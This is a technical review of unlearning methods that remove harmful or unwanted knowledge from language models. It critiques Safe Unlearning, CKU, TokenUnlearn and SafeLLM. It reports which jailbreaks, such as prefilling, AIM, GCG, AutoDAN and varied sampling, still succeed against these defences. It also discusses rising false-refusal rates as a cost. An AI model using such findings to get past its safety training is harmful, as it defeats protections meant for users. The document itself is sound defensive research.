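Zhang and colleagues later repeated the comparison on newer models, including three Qwen2.5 models from 2024 with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters. One attack in this comparison, which writes the beginning of the model's reply, succeeded 76% to 91% of the time after refusal training and never after Safe Unlearning. Qi and colleagues found that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens. This may explain the difference, since a loss over the whole harmful answer also lowers the probability of the later tokens.

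The averages hide some failures. After Safe Unlearning, Vicuna still gave an unsafe answer to at least one version of the question for 45% of the GPTFuzzer questions, and Mistral did so for 70%. Zhang and colleagues say many of these answers only agreed to help without giving any harmful details, so the real figures may be considerably lower, but they did not recount them.

### Do harmful answers share a structure?

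Surprisingly, unlearning the harmful answers to 100 questions without jailbreaks also protects against different questions with jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to harmful answers having more in common than the prompts that lead to them. Jailbreaks can make the same question look very different to a model, but the answers still use similar phrases and steps, and the model's internal representations of them are similar. Unlearning some answers should therefore weaken others.

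Part of their evidence is a plot of the model's final-layer vectors. The jailbreaks moved the harmful questions into new clusters, while the harmful answers stayed together, apart from the harmless answers. I wouldn't put much weight on this plot, since it reduces thousands of dimensions to two. The harmless answers also came from harmless questions, so the topics alone might explain the separation. And a gap between the groups doesn't show that unlearning relied on it.

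After unlearning, the probability of the opening "Here are a few ways" in an answer to one new harmful question fell from 0.42 to about 10⁻¹¹. In an answer about Christmas traditions, the probability of a similar opening fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. The model had evidently learned to avoid the phrase only in harmful answers, even though the loss never marked any token as harmful.

Vicuna's perplexity on harmful answers to the GPTFuzzer questions also rose, from 3.4 to about 110,000. But the same uncensored model wrote both these answers and the training answers, so some of the increase could come from unlearning that model's style. The attack success rates don't have this problem because they are based on Vicuna's own answers.

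If the explanation is right, unlearning should work less well where harmful answers have little in common. Zhang and colleagues report that persuasive articles are harder to unlearn. Two sets of bomb-making instructions share materials and steps, but two articles defending the same falsehood can use entirely different arguments. They illustrate this difference with a few sampled answers but don't measure the overlap. A better test would check whether protection on new questions declines as the answers to those questions have less in common with the training answers.

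The overlap that Orgad and colleagues found between types of harm gives the explanation some independent support. However, because their edited models refused more often, they infer that some of the deleted weights normally suppress refusals. Safe Unlearning may also work partly by making models more cautious in general, since it tripled Vicuna's false refusal rate. But general caution can't explain the whole effect, because refusal training raised that rate even further and gave much less protection.

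### CKU: freezing the useful neurons

CKU comes closer to editing particular parts of the network, though it looks for useful knowledge and not for harmful knowledge. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, kept Eraser's gradient ascent loss, its 520 questions and its uncensored model, but dropped the two protective terms. They protected harmless abilities by limiting which weights could change:

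1. They ran the model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with good answers, and gave each feed-forward weight the score that Orgad and colleagues used, without its sign and averaged over these answers.
2. They ranked the neurons in each layer by these scores and froze the top 80%, by setting their gradients to zero.
3. They trained the remaining neurons in layers 8 to 12 on the loss $\max(0, \lambda + L_f)$, with $\lambda = 1.5$.

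The team tested CKU on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the Llama-2 results. The first three columns use Eraser's 417 reworded questions. GCG and AutoDAN are automated searches for jailbreak prompts. The fourth attack varies how the model samples tokens and omits the developer's usual safety instructions.

| Training | AIM | GCG | AutoDAN | Varied sampling | Benchmark accuracy |
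|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 10.8% | 4.1% | 27.1% | 92% | 57.5% |
| Refusal training | 0.5% | 1.0% | 16.1% | 81% | 57.0% |
| Eraser | 8.2% | 1.4% | 17.3% | 79% | 57.4% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.7% | 1.9% | 13.7% | 73% | 57.4% |
| CKU | 0.5% | 1.7% | 12.7% | 71% | 57.5% |

CKU does well here, but its lead over Safe Unlearning is small, and all the methods do badly against varied sampling. The attack success rates are also crude, because any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a successful attack. A nonsense reply therefore counts as harmful, and a harmful reply that includes an apology counts as safe. With AIM on the AdvBench questions, the same original Llama-2 model had an attack success rate of 3.3% in these tests and 19.6% in Eraser's, where GPT-3.5 judged the answers.

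The most relevant result for methods that edit chosen neurons is a control in which the team froze random neurons. GCG succeeded 2.2% of the time with random neurons frozen, compared with 1.2% with the scored neurons frozen. These percentages match 9 and 5 successes out of 417 questions, so the difference may be four answers. Average accuracy was 57.4% with random neurons and 57.9% with scored ones. The team describes the loss from random selection as "considerable performance degradation", but a half-point drop in accuracy doesn't support that. Most of the benefit seems to come from unlearning the answers while changing few weights, and much less from the choice of neurons. The team also chose the 80% figure and the layers using the same attack and benchmarks as in its final results, which may make CKU look slightly better than it is.

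Wang and colleagues tested all three defences on a broader set of 70,000 jailbreak prompts from six methods. On Llama-2, the attack success rate fell from 21.2% to between 8.2% and 14.8%. On Llama-3, it fell only from 16.4% to between 14.1% and 15.9%. They built this test for a competing defence and, as in the CKU paper, used refusal phrases to judge the answers. Still, the results suggest that unlearning whole answers generalises less reliably than the Safe Unlearning results imply. They also found that jailbreaks could still work through parameters that Eraser had left largely intact.

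### What a token-level method would have to show

Li and colleagues say that SafeLLM, their token-level method, is more robust to unseen attacks than supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Safe Unlearning also beat both on unseen attacks, though it weights every token in an answer equally. SafeLLM's advantage could therefore come simply from making harmful answers less likely, rather than from finding the right tokens or layers.

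To separate the two, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same harmful answers with the same retain set, lowering the probability of whole answers in one copy and of only selected tokens in the other. A method that edits selected layers also needs a control like CKU's, with layers chosen at random.

Token selection may help more with protecting harmless behaviour. Eraser needed extra training data to keep ordinary knowledge about the chemicals in the harmful answers it unlearned. Safe Unlearning kept most of this kind of knowledge. Its models gave useful answers to 97 or 98 of 100 related harmless questions, but they refused about a fifth or more of the harmless questions in XSTest. A token-level method that matched their protection with a smaller retain set or fewer false refusals would have an advantage over them.

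## Unlearning selected words: TokenUnlearn and related methods

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, tested whether unlearning selected tokens works better than unlearning whole answers. Their method, TokenUnlearn, applies an existing unlearning loss mainly to the tokens that seem to carry the unwanted knowledge. In all 80 reported comparisons, its stricter version beat the same loss applied to every token. However, the tests concern facts, not harmful answers to jailbreaks, and other work suggests that choosing the right tokens achieves little without a suitable loss.

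### How TokenUnlearn scores an answer

The method starts with a question and the answer that the model should forget:

1. A language parser finds the nouns in the question, and TokenUnlearn masks them all.
2. The model reads the answer twice, once after the full question $q$ and once after the masked question $\tilde q$. Each answer token $a_i$ gets a score for how much its log-probability changes:

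$$\Delta_i = \left|\log p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}) - \log p(a_i \mid \tilde q, a_{<i})\right|$$

3. Each token also gets an entropy score, which measures how uncertain the model was just before that token. Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary:

$$H_i = -\sum_v p(v \mid q, a_{<i}) \log p(v \mid q, a_{<i})$$

4. TokenUnlearn rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 within the answer and combines them as $\phi_i = 0.7\,\bar\Delta_i + 0.3\,\bar H_i$.
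5. Hard selection gives the top 20% of tokens a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Soft weighting gives every token a weight proportional to $e^{\phi_i/0.5}$.

Wu and Zhou include entropy to catch facts that the model has learned only weakly, which masking might miss. Training combines the weighted unlearning loss with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on a set of invented authors. One of its questions is what genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in, and the answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." The table scores this answer with made-up probabilities, treating each word as one token.

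| Token | Probability, full question | Probability, nouns masked | Change in log-probability | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen | 0.95 | 0.01 | 4.55 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| Montenegro | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| predominantly | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| genre | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Historical | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 1.1 | 0.41 |
| Fiction | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00 |

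The other four words score 0.10 or less. Hard selection keeps two of the ten tokens, "Carmen" and "Historical". "Historical" is the fact to forget, and "Fiction" scores close to zero because it is nearly certain after "Historical".

"Carmen" scores highest only because the answer repeats a name that the mask removed from the question. By the time the model reaches "Historical", the name has already appeared in the answer, so the mask matters less. The method may therefore give higher scores to words copied from the question, even though these aren't the words the model should forget.

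Soft weighting is much gentler. In this example, it gives "Historical" about 2.3 times the weight of "Fiction". Because scores run from 0 to 1, no token can get more than about 7.4 times the weight of another in the same answer.

### The signal-to-noise argument

Wu and Zhou argue that most tokens in an answer only add noise to the training. Each token has a gradient $g_i$, the direction in which its loss pushes the weights, and the overall update is the weighted sum $\hat g = \sum_i \omega_i g_i$. They suppose that moving the weights along certain directions, together called $U$, removes the unwanted knowledge. The signal is the part of the update that lies in $U$, and the noise is the part at right angles to it:

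$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert P_U\, \hat g \rVert^2}{\lVert P_{U^\perp}\, \hat g \rVert^2}$$

Here $P_U$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in $U$, and $P_{U^\perp}$ keeps only the rest. The argument assumes that the average gradient of a knowledge-bearing token lies entirely in $U$, and that the average gradient of any other token lies entirely in $U^\perp$. Dropping the other tokens then reduces the noise without losing any signal on average.

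Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, 20 of them carry the knowledge, and all 100 add the same amount of noise. Dropping the other 80 leaves a fifth of the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio becomes five times better. The proof guarantees this improvement only if the noise from different tokens is uncorrelated, because otherwise it compares only upper limits on the noise.

The argument depends heavily on the two kinds of gradient being orthogonal (at right angles), which Wu and Zhou assume but do not measure. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) shows that this matters because the dot product between the gradients of the forget set and the retain set determines how much retained performance a model must lose to forget by a given amount. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measured angles of about 3° to 65° between such gradients, depending on the type of model and its training.

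These angles compare whole examples rather than individual tokens. Forget and retain examples share many ordinary words, so their gradients might overlap even if the assumption held for each token. Still, exact separation seems unlikely, since a word like "Historical" also appears in many sentences that the model should remember.

### Results on invented authors and hazardous knowledge

The TOFU benchmark has 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 answers, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, nothing about them should be in the model's earlier training data. Researchers can therefore fine-tune another copy of the original model on only the retained authors and use it as the ideal result for comparison.

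The main measure of forgetting compares the probabilities that the two models assign to true and false answers. For each question, the truth ratio is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded correct one, after adjusting for length. A statistical test then compares the two models' truth ratios on questions about the forgotten authors. Its p-value is the forget quality, and a value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the models. Model utility combines nine scores for other invented authors, real authors and general knowledge.

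Wu and Zhou used the 10% split and also measured extraction strength, which is based on how much of an answer the model needs to see before it can finish the rest word for word. If it needs the first three of ten tokens, the score is 0.7. They tested four losses:

- gradient ascent
- weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which pushes less on tokens that are already improbable
- negative preference optimisation (NPO), the loss behind Safe Unlearning
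- representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the model's internal vectors on forget data towards a random direction.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B with hard selection. Before unlearning, extraction strength was 0.81 on the forgotten authors and 0.84 on the retained ones, and utility was 0.62.

| Loss | Tokens | Extraction, forgotten (lower is better) | Extraction, retained (higher is better) | Utility |
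|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | All | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| | Selected | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| WGA | All | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| | Selected | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| NPO | All | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| | Selected | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| RMU | All | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| | Selected | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

Hard selection also improved every score for Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) and Qwen-3-8B. Soft weighting usually helped too, but with NPO, for example, it reduced Llama's utility from 0.60 to 0.55.

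The second benchmark covers knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. To avoid publishing dangerous details, they asked about related knowledge, such as the components of an attack. They consider a model unlikely to have the knowledge needed for misuse if it scores low, and guessing among the four options scores about 25%. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows.

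To check what the models retained, Wu and Zhou used the biology and cybersecurity questions and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. NPO gave the lowest biology scores in both models.

| Model | Tokens unlearned with NPO | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | None | 64.1% | 46.3% | 57.9% |
| | All | 34.7% | 25.5% | 54.8% |
| | Selected | 32.8% | 24.8% | 56.9% |
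| Qwen-3-8B | None | 75.9% | 54.3% | 66.3% |
| | All | 42.6% | 28.0% | 57.1% |
| | Selected | 40.8% | 25.4% | 61.6% |

Here, token selection did more to protect general knowledge than to remove hazardous knowledge. It improved the removal of biology knowledge by less than two points in both models, or about 24 of the benchmark's 1,273 biology questions. In Qwen, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 4.5 points higher with selection than without it.

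The consistent results are encouraging, but they don't show that TokenUnlearn picks the right tokens, because Wu and Zhou report no control with a random 20% of tokens. Hard selection also sums the unlearning loss over a fifth as many tokens while the penalty on the retain set keeps the same weight, so the penalty has more relative influence. That could explain some of the better retention, though probably not the better forgetting.

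Extraction strength can also mislead, because it requires an exact match. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) point out in *Learning What to Forget* that a model scores zero if it gets only the last token wrong. They compared their method with one that selects nouns, and the two had almost the same gap in extraction strength between retained and forgotten authors (0.72 and 0.71). When a language model judged the meaning of the answers, their method's overall score was more than twice that of the noun-selecting method.

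### Using entropy alone

Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, dropped the masking and weighted tokens only by entropy. Their method, entropy-guided token weighting (ETW), gives a token in an answer of $n$ tokens the weight

$$\omega_i = \frac{n H_i}{\sum_j H_j}$$

The weights always add up to $n$, so ETW redistributes the unlearning loss without shrinking it. This avoids one of the problems with comparing TokenUnlearn to its baselines. The weighting is based on the idea that a model has few alternatives to a word like "the" but many to a name or a genre.

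ETW's best result is that it closely matched a model trained without the forgotten authors. In Llama-3.2-1B on the 10% split, the original model assigned the informative tokens an average probability of 0.957. The ETW model and the model trained without those authors both assigned them 0.415, compared with 0.578 after plain gradient ascent.

How well entropy identifies informative words depends on how those words are labeled. Koh and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random informative token above a random other token. On labels from earlier research, ETW beat every alternative they tested by at least 0.06. When they used key phrases extracted by a fine-tuned model as labels instead, ETW still came first, but its AUC fell to 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

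On WMDP, ETW had no clear advantage over the simpler rule of selecting named entities. Koh and colleagues tuned each method so that a 3-billion-parameter model's MMLU score fell from 45% to about 35%. ETW and the named-entity rule then both scored 36.5% on biology, and the named-entity rule did slightly better on cybersecurity.

### Learning which tokens to forget

Yüce and colleagues define a token as forgettable if a model can forget it without doing worse on the retain set. Such a token probably belongs to the unwanted knowledge, while one that the model can never forget without damage is probably ordinary language. They prove that minimising a joint loss over the model's weights and the token choices finds the right tokens, provided that the two kinds of token are clearly separate and the number to select is not too high.

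Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU) trains a small scorer that reads the model's internal vector at each token and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Every token starts with a weight of 0.5. Training then alternates between the model and the scorer. When the model trains, the unlearning loss lowers the probability of the answer's tokens, while the retain loss preserves the probability of those the model needs elsewhere. When the scorer trains, its objective improves most when it raises the weights of tokens that the model has suppressed.

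On the 10% split with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ATWU had the highest net score, 91.7. This score is the percentage reduction in correct answers about forgotten authors, in the worst case over several versions of each question, minus the percentage loss on retained authors. JensUn, a method that unlearns whole answers, came second with 88.3, but its replies to ordinary instructions became very repetitive. RMU was third with 85.9. It did far better here than in earlier comparisons because Yüce and colleagues tuned every method carefully. Wu and Zhou tuned their selection settings on TOFU, so some of their advantage over existing methods could also come from tuning.

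The most informative experiment used existing labels of the tokens that carry each fact, instead of a method's guesses. Yüce and colleagues combined these labels with two losses in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct: plain gradient ascent and a saturating loss, $p^\beta \log p$, which has a minimum, as Eraser's does. The table shows the net scores.

| Tokens unlearned | Plain gradient ascent | Saturating loss |
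|---|---|---|
| All | Not reported | 41.5 |
| Labelled as carrying the fact | 39.5 | 86.2 |
| Weighted by ATWU's scorer | 27.2 | 58.5 |

The saturating loss alone did poorly, and so did near-perfect token selection with plain gradient ascent. Combining the saturating loss with near-perfect selection more than doubled the score. This is the best evidence here that choosing tokens can help, because the two results for the saturating loss differ mainly in which tokens it covers. Adjusting the saturating loss to the scorer's confidence raised ATWU's own score to 78.1, closer to the result with labels.

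In the same tests, ETW scored 39.4 with plain gradient ascent, slightly below the saturating loss on all tokens. Yet entropy was among the better ways to find the facts in ATWU's comparison of token scores. Each result comes from a single run.

*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) also trains on the unselected tokens. It applies an unlearning loss to the target tokens and a retain loss to the rest of the same answer, so training actively preserves the ordinary words instead of only excluding them from unlearning.

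### Choosing a layer for each token

All these methods select which tokens to unlearn, but the optimiser determines where the network changes. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead unlearns every token of the answer and selects a layer for each one, which makes it closer to methods that edit activation pathways.

Kim and colleagues first tested where in its layers a model determines the next token. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all the TOFU authors and another without 5% of them. Given the preceding tokens of the correct answer, the second copy predicted the next token correctly 61% of the time on the omitted authors. They then replaced the second copy's residual stream at one layer with the vector from the first copy. When the vector came from a late enough layer, accuracy rose to 100%. The first copy's vector must have contained the missing information, and the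 second copy's remaining layers could turn it into the right token without having learned the fact.

The layer where this starts to work varied widely between tokens. To estimate it, TULIP converts the residual stream into token probabilities after each layer, as Lee and colleagues did with a swear word, and finds the first layer from which the target stays the most likely token. TULIP's loss is the squared cosine similarity between the normalised residual stream at that layer and the target token's output vector. Minimising this loss makes the two vectors perpendicular, so the residual stream no longer favours the token there. The loss changes only that layer and earlier ones, while a separate term keeps the model's internal vectors on the retain set close to their original values.

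On the 5% split with Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP reached a forget quality of 0.89, against 0.54 for the next best method, and preserved utility better. That method's results varied greatly over three runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. TULIP also did better than using the best single layer for every token, which supports choosing layers for each token. When Kim and colleagues applied NPO at TULIP's layers, utility rose from 0.86 to 0.95, so the choice of layer can help other losses too.

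TULIP doesn't identify particular feed-forward neurons or layers as the source of a word. The layer where a token becomes the most likely one may only add to what earlier layers computed, and the loss can change attention weights as well as feed-forward weights.

### From facts to harmful answers

Token selection is easier on TOFU than it would be on harmful instructions. An author's genre or birthplace usually takes up a few words, and the rest of the sentence is mostly grammar. Harmful instructions can consist entirely of ordinary words, so the harm may lie in how the steps fit together. If so, no small set of tokens contains it, and both the noun mask and the entropy score could miss it. Maini and colleagues left unlearning bad behaviour out of TOFU because they saw alignment as a separate field.

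WMDP covers more dangerous knowledge, but its multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can write usable instructions. Wu and Zhou did not test TokenUnlearn against jailbreaks, and they note that adversarial prompts or further training might recover what it removed.

The few jailbreak tests on TOFU, which cover only facts about invented authors, give mixed results. The method in *Decouple to Forget* (2026), which targets selected spans of text, kept most of its forgetting under AIM, the role-play jailbreak from Eraser's tests, though every method the paper tested did worse under the attack than without it. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) found that an adversarial conversation could completely undo the forgetting from one gradient-based method.

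For harmful requests, *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) found that unlearning a list of harmful examples cut the attack success rate on those questions to nearly zero but left it substantially higher on jailbreaks. That baseline didn't select tokens, so selecting them might generalise better. Li and colleagues test a token-level method, SafeLLM, directly on jailbreaks. It starts from the harmful words in a model's own output.

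## SafeLLM: tracing a harmful token to a feed-forward layer

SafeLLM, which Li and colleagues released in August 2025, edits the weights behind a model's harmful answers. A detector first classifies an answer as harmful or harmless. If the answer is harmful, a tracer selects one token in it and identifies the feed-forward layer that contributes most to that token. A final step edits that layer to make the token improbable.

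SafeLLM's published formula for choosing which token to trace favours the wrong tokens, and nothing in the tracer measures harm. Research on factual knowledge suggests that, even with a better formula, tracing a token to a layer is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

### Detecting a harmful answer

SafeLLM lets the model answer a prompt and gives the answer a harm score:

$$f = \alpha P_{\text{toxic}} + (1-\alpha)\, P_{\text{LLM}}$$

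$P_{\text{toxic}}$ comes from an external classifier and $P_{\text{LLM}}$ from the model itself. To compute $P_{\text{LLM}}$, SafeLLM prompts the model to classify its own answer as (A) harmless or (B) harmful and takes the probability of "B". If $f$ is above a threshold, SafeLLM proceeds to tracing. Otherwise it does not change the weights.

Li and colleagues used RAIN for the classifier. RAIN generates text by having a language model evaluate its own drafts, so the two halves of the score may be more alike than the word "external" suggests.

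The constant $\alpha$ can be fixed, but Li and colleagues prefer to recalculate it for each answer:

$$\alpha = \frac{P_{\text{toxic}}}{P_{\text{toxic}} + P_{\text{LLM}}}$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. SafeLLM calls this score "confidence-weighted", but it favours whichever of the classifier and the model gives the higher harm score. Suppose the classifier puts the chance of harm at 0.1 and the model puts it at 0.7. The classifier is quite confident that the answer is harmless, yet it gets only an eighth of the weight. The combined score is about 0.63, compared with 0.4 for an even mix.

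The table shows how the choice of $\alpha$ affected the attack success rate and the detector's false positive rate.

| $\alpha$ | Attack success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.50 | 6.8% | 4.2% |
| 0.75 | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Recalculated for each answer | 6.3% | 3.5% |

In the text, Li and colleagues give different figures for the last row (an attack success rate of 5.9% and a false positive rate of 2.6%) and claim that this version beats every fixed setting. But in the table, a fixed $\alpha$ of 0.75 has fewer false positives.

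The false positive rates are also odd. The recalculated score is never lower than an even mix (apart from the effect of the tiny constant), so at the same threshold it should flag at least as many harmless answers, but the table shows fewer. Li and colleagues describe the threshold as "dynamically calibrated", so it may have differed between the rows, in which case the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of $\alpha$. They also did not report results for the classifier or the model's judgement alone, so it is unclear whether mixing the two helps.

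### Choosing a token

Once the detector flags an answer, SafeLLM scores each token $w$ in it:

$$S(w) = m_i\,(v_i \cdot e_w) \times \log p(w)$$

The first factor in a token's score is a neuron's contribution to the token's logit, which comes from the key-value account of feed-forward layers. Li and colleagues multiply this contribution by the token's log-probability to account for how often the model generates the token. The token with the highest score becomes the target.

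However, a probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is never positive. Multiplying by the logarithm reverses the ranking, so the more a neuron promotes a token, the lower the token's score. The made-up example below has four tokens from one answer.

| Token | Contribution | Probability | Log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful word | 3.0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | −2.08 |
| Ordinary word, strongly promoted | 4.0 | 0.40 | −0.92 | −3.67 |
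| Ordinary word, nearly certain | 0.5 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary word, suppressed | −0.5 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 1.50 |

The word that the neuron makes less likely gets the highest score. If every contribution were positive, the formula would give higher scores to tokens that the neuron promotes only weakly and to tokens that were nearly certain anyway.

This may be an error in the write-up but not in the code. The formula contains no measure of harm, so changing the sign can't solve the problem. With the sign reversed, SafeLLM would choose the strongly promoted ordinary word instead of the harmful one. Multiplying by the probability instead of its logarithm gives the same result here (1.6 against 1.5).

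Li and colleagues do describe a test that measures harm. It removes a token from the answer and checks how far the detector's score falls:

$$\Delta(w) = f(\text{answer}) - f(\text{answer without } w)$$

SafeLLM introduces this test just before the formula for $S$, but neither that formula nor the step-by-step algorithm uses it. SafeLLM could have used the test to shortlist harmful tokens, then picked the one that the feed-forward layers promote most. This would require an extra detector run for each token, or 200 runs for a 200-token answer.

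The removal test would still miss some harm. If an answer contains two words that each make it clearly harmful, removing either one may barely change the score. Removing any single word may also have little effect when harmful instructions are made up entirely of ordinary words.

It is also unclear what SafeLLM scores. In the algorithm, the subscript $i$ numbers the tokens of the answer, but in the formula for a feed-forward layer it numbers the neurons. Li and colleagues don't explain which neuron's contribution counts, or whether to add up all the contributions. The algorithm returns a single token, but some of their examples of suppressed text are phrases of several words. Others are single words such as "viruses" and "counterfeit", which a model also needs for harmless questions.

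### Choosing a layer

To find the layer behind the chosen token, SafeLLM sets the output of one feed-forward layer to zero, measures the token's new probability, and repeats this for every layer. It selects the layer with the largest drop:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell \left[\,p(w) - p_\ell(w)\,\right]$$

Here $p_\ell(w)$ is the token's probability with layer $\ell$ switched off. If a token's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.10 without layer 6 but only to 0.35 without layer 12, SafeLLM chooses layer 6. Li and colleagues describe the edit in one place as affecting a single layer and in another as covering several of the top layers.

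Unlike the dot-product score, switching off a layer also captures indirect effects through later layers. But it can't distinguish a layer that promotes the harmful word from one that the model needs for almost everything. When Duan and colleagues extended their edit of Mistral-7B down to layer 2, they badly damaged the model's language ability. Switching off such a layer would probably make most sensible tokens less likely, harmful or not. SafeLLM could correct for this by subtracting the average drop for harmless tokens, but its algorithm doesn't.

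### Tracing 2,000 harmful words in GPT-J

Li and colleagues took 2,000 examples of harmful words from Kaggle, a dataset-sharing website, and traced their origins in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For each word and layer, they calculated every neuron's contribution to the word's logit and recorded the largest, smallest and mean contributions.

In layers 5 to 8, the largest contribution rises sharply, so at least one neuron there strongly promotes the word. After layer 22, the smallest contribution falls sharply, so some neurons there suppress it. Li and colleagues conclude that a few dominant neurons control each word and that editing a few layers could suppress that word.

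The largest contribution is weak evidence for dominant neurons. Each feed-forward layer in GPT-J has 16,384 neurons, and the largest of so many numbers will be far from the average even if no neuron is special. For example, if the contributions were random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest would typically be about 0.4. The share of a layer's total effect that comes from its top ten or hundred neurons would be more informative.

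Li and colleagues then compared whole layers and found that layers 1 and 2 had a disproportionate share of the total contribution, while layers 3 to 18 had more even shares. They interpret this as early layers amplifying harmful knowledge. But this comparison used a different measure, which is in effect the length of each layer's output vector divided by the sum of the lengths for all layers:

$$\text{share}_\ell = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{FFN}_\ell \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \mathrm{FFN}_k \rVert}$$

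The length of a layer's output vector doesn't show whether the layer promotes a harmful word, because that depends on the vector's direction. So layers 1 and 2 may make large changes to the residual stream without promoting harmful words, while layers 5 to 8 contain the neurons that directly favour them.

As a check, Li and colleagues compared the neurons' contributions to harmful words with those of randomly selected neurons, and found that a small number of neurons contributed far more than the rest. This shows that neurons differ in how much they affect a given harmful word, but they probably differ for ordinary words such as "table" too. To show that some layers specialise in harmful words, they would need to trace 2,000 ordinary words of similar frequency and find a different pattern.

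### Can one neuron stand for one word?

SafeLLM's tracing would be easier to trust if each neuron had a clear role. Several studies from late 2026 suggest that the mixing of unrelated concepts within neurons is a smaller problem than it seemed. Researchers have often argued that this mixing occurs and would make the effects of changing a neuron unpredictable.

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron has two poles because its activation coefficient can be positive or negative, and the two signs can serve different purposes. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. Cammarata calls the new claim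 a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to the idea that only a few neurons matter at a time. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward networks for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those networks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered much more than the others, but some were "genuinely polysemantic", meaning they had several unrelated roles.

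That result comes from one model. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Larger models need more neurons for each token, though these make up a smaller share of the total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises about twentyfold. Finding a handful of responsible neurons may therefore get harder as models grow, even if each neuron is readable.

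SafeLLM interprets neurons by their output, so the most relevant results are about what neurons add to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes the dot product of that output with a token's embedding a more believable measure of what the neuron promotes, although Geva and colleagues had little success with it in the lower layers.

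But a neuron with one clear meaning can still have many uses. Shone and Dunlap, who did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Suppressing that neuron to stop the model from naming the tool would also affect its answers about the Bible. I expect the same problem with a word like "viruses", and neurons with clearer meanings would not remove it.

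Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A tracer that followed only the top neuron would probably miss most of them. SafeLLM edits a layer's whole output matrix, which helps within that layer but not if the relevant neurons are in several layers.

A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons could be used to detect harmful text. They generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The post also compared models' neurons before and after unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. So reading neurons may be more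 useful for checking an edit than for choosing where to make it.

### Does tracing find the right layer to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the seemingly obvious assumption that an editor should change the layer where the unwanted information is. They tested it on facts such as the location of a landmark, mainly in GPT-J, the same model as in SafeLLM's tracing study.

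They located each fact with causal tracing:

1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and recorded the probability of the right answer, which was 0.923.
2. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability fell to 0.001.
3. They ran the noisy prompt again, but restored the original feed-forward outputs at a few neighbouring layers. If the right answer became likely again, those layers carried the information.

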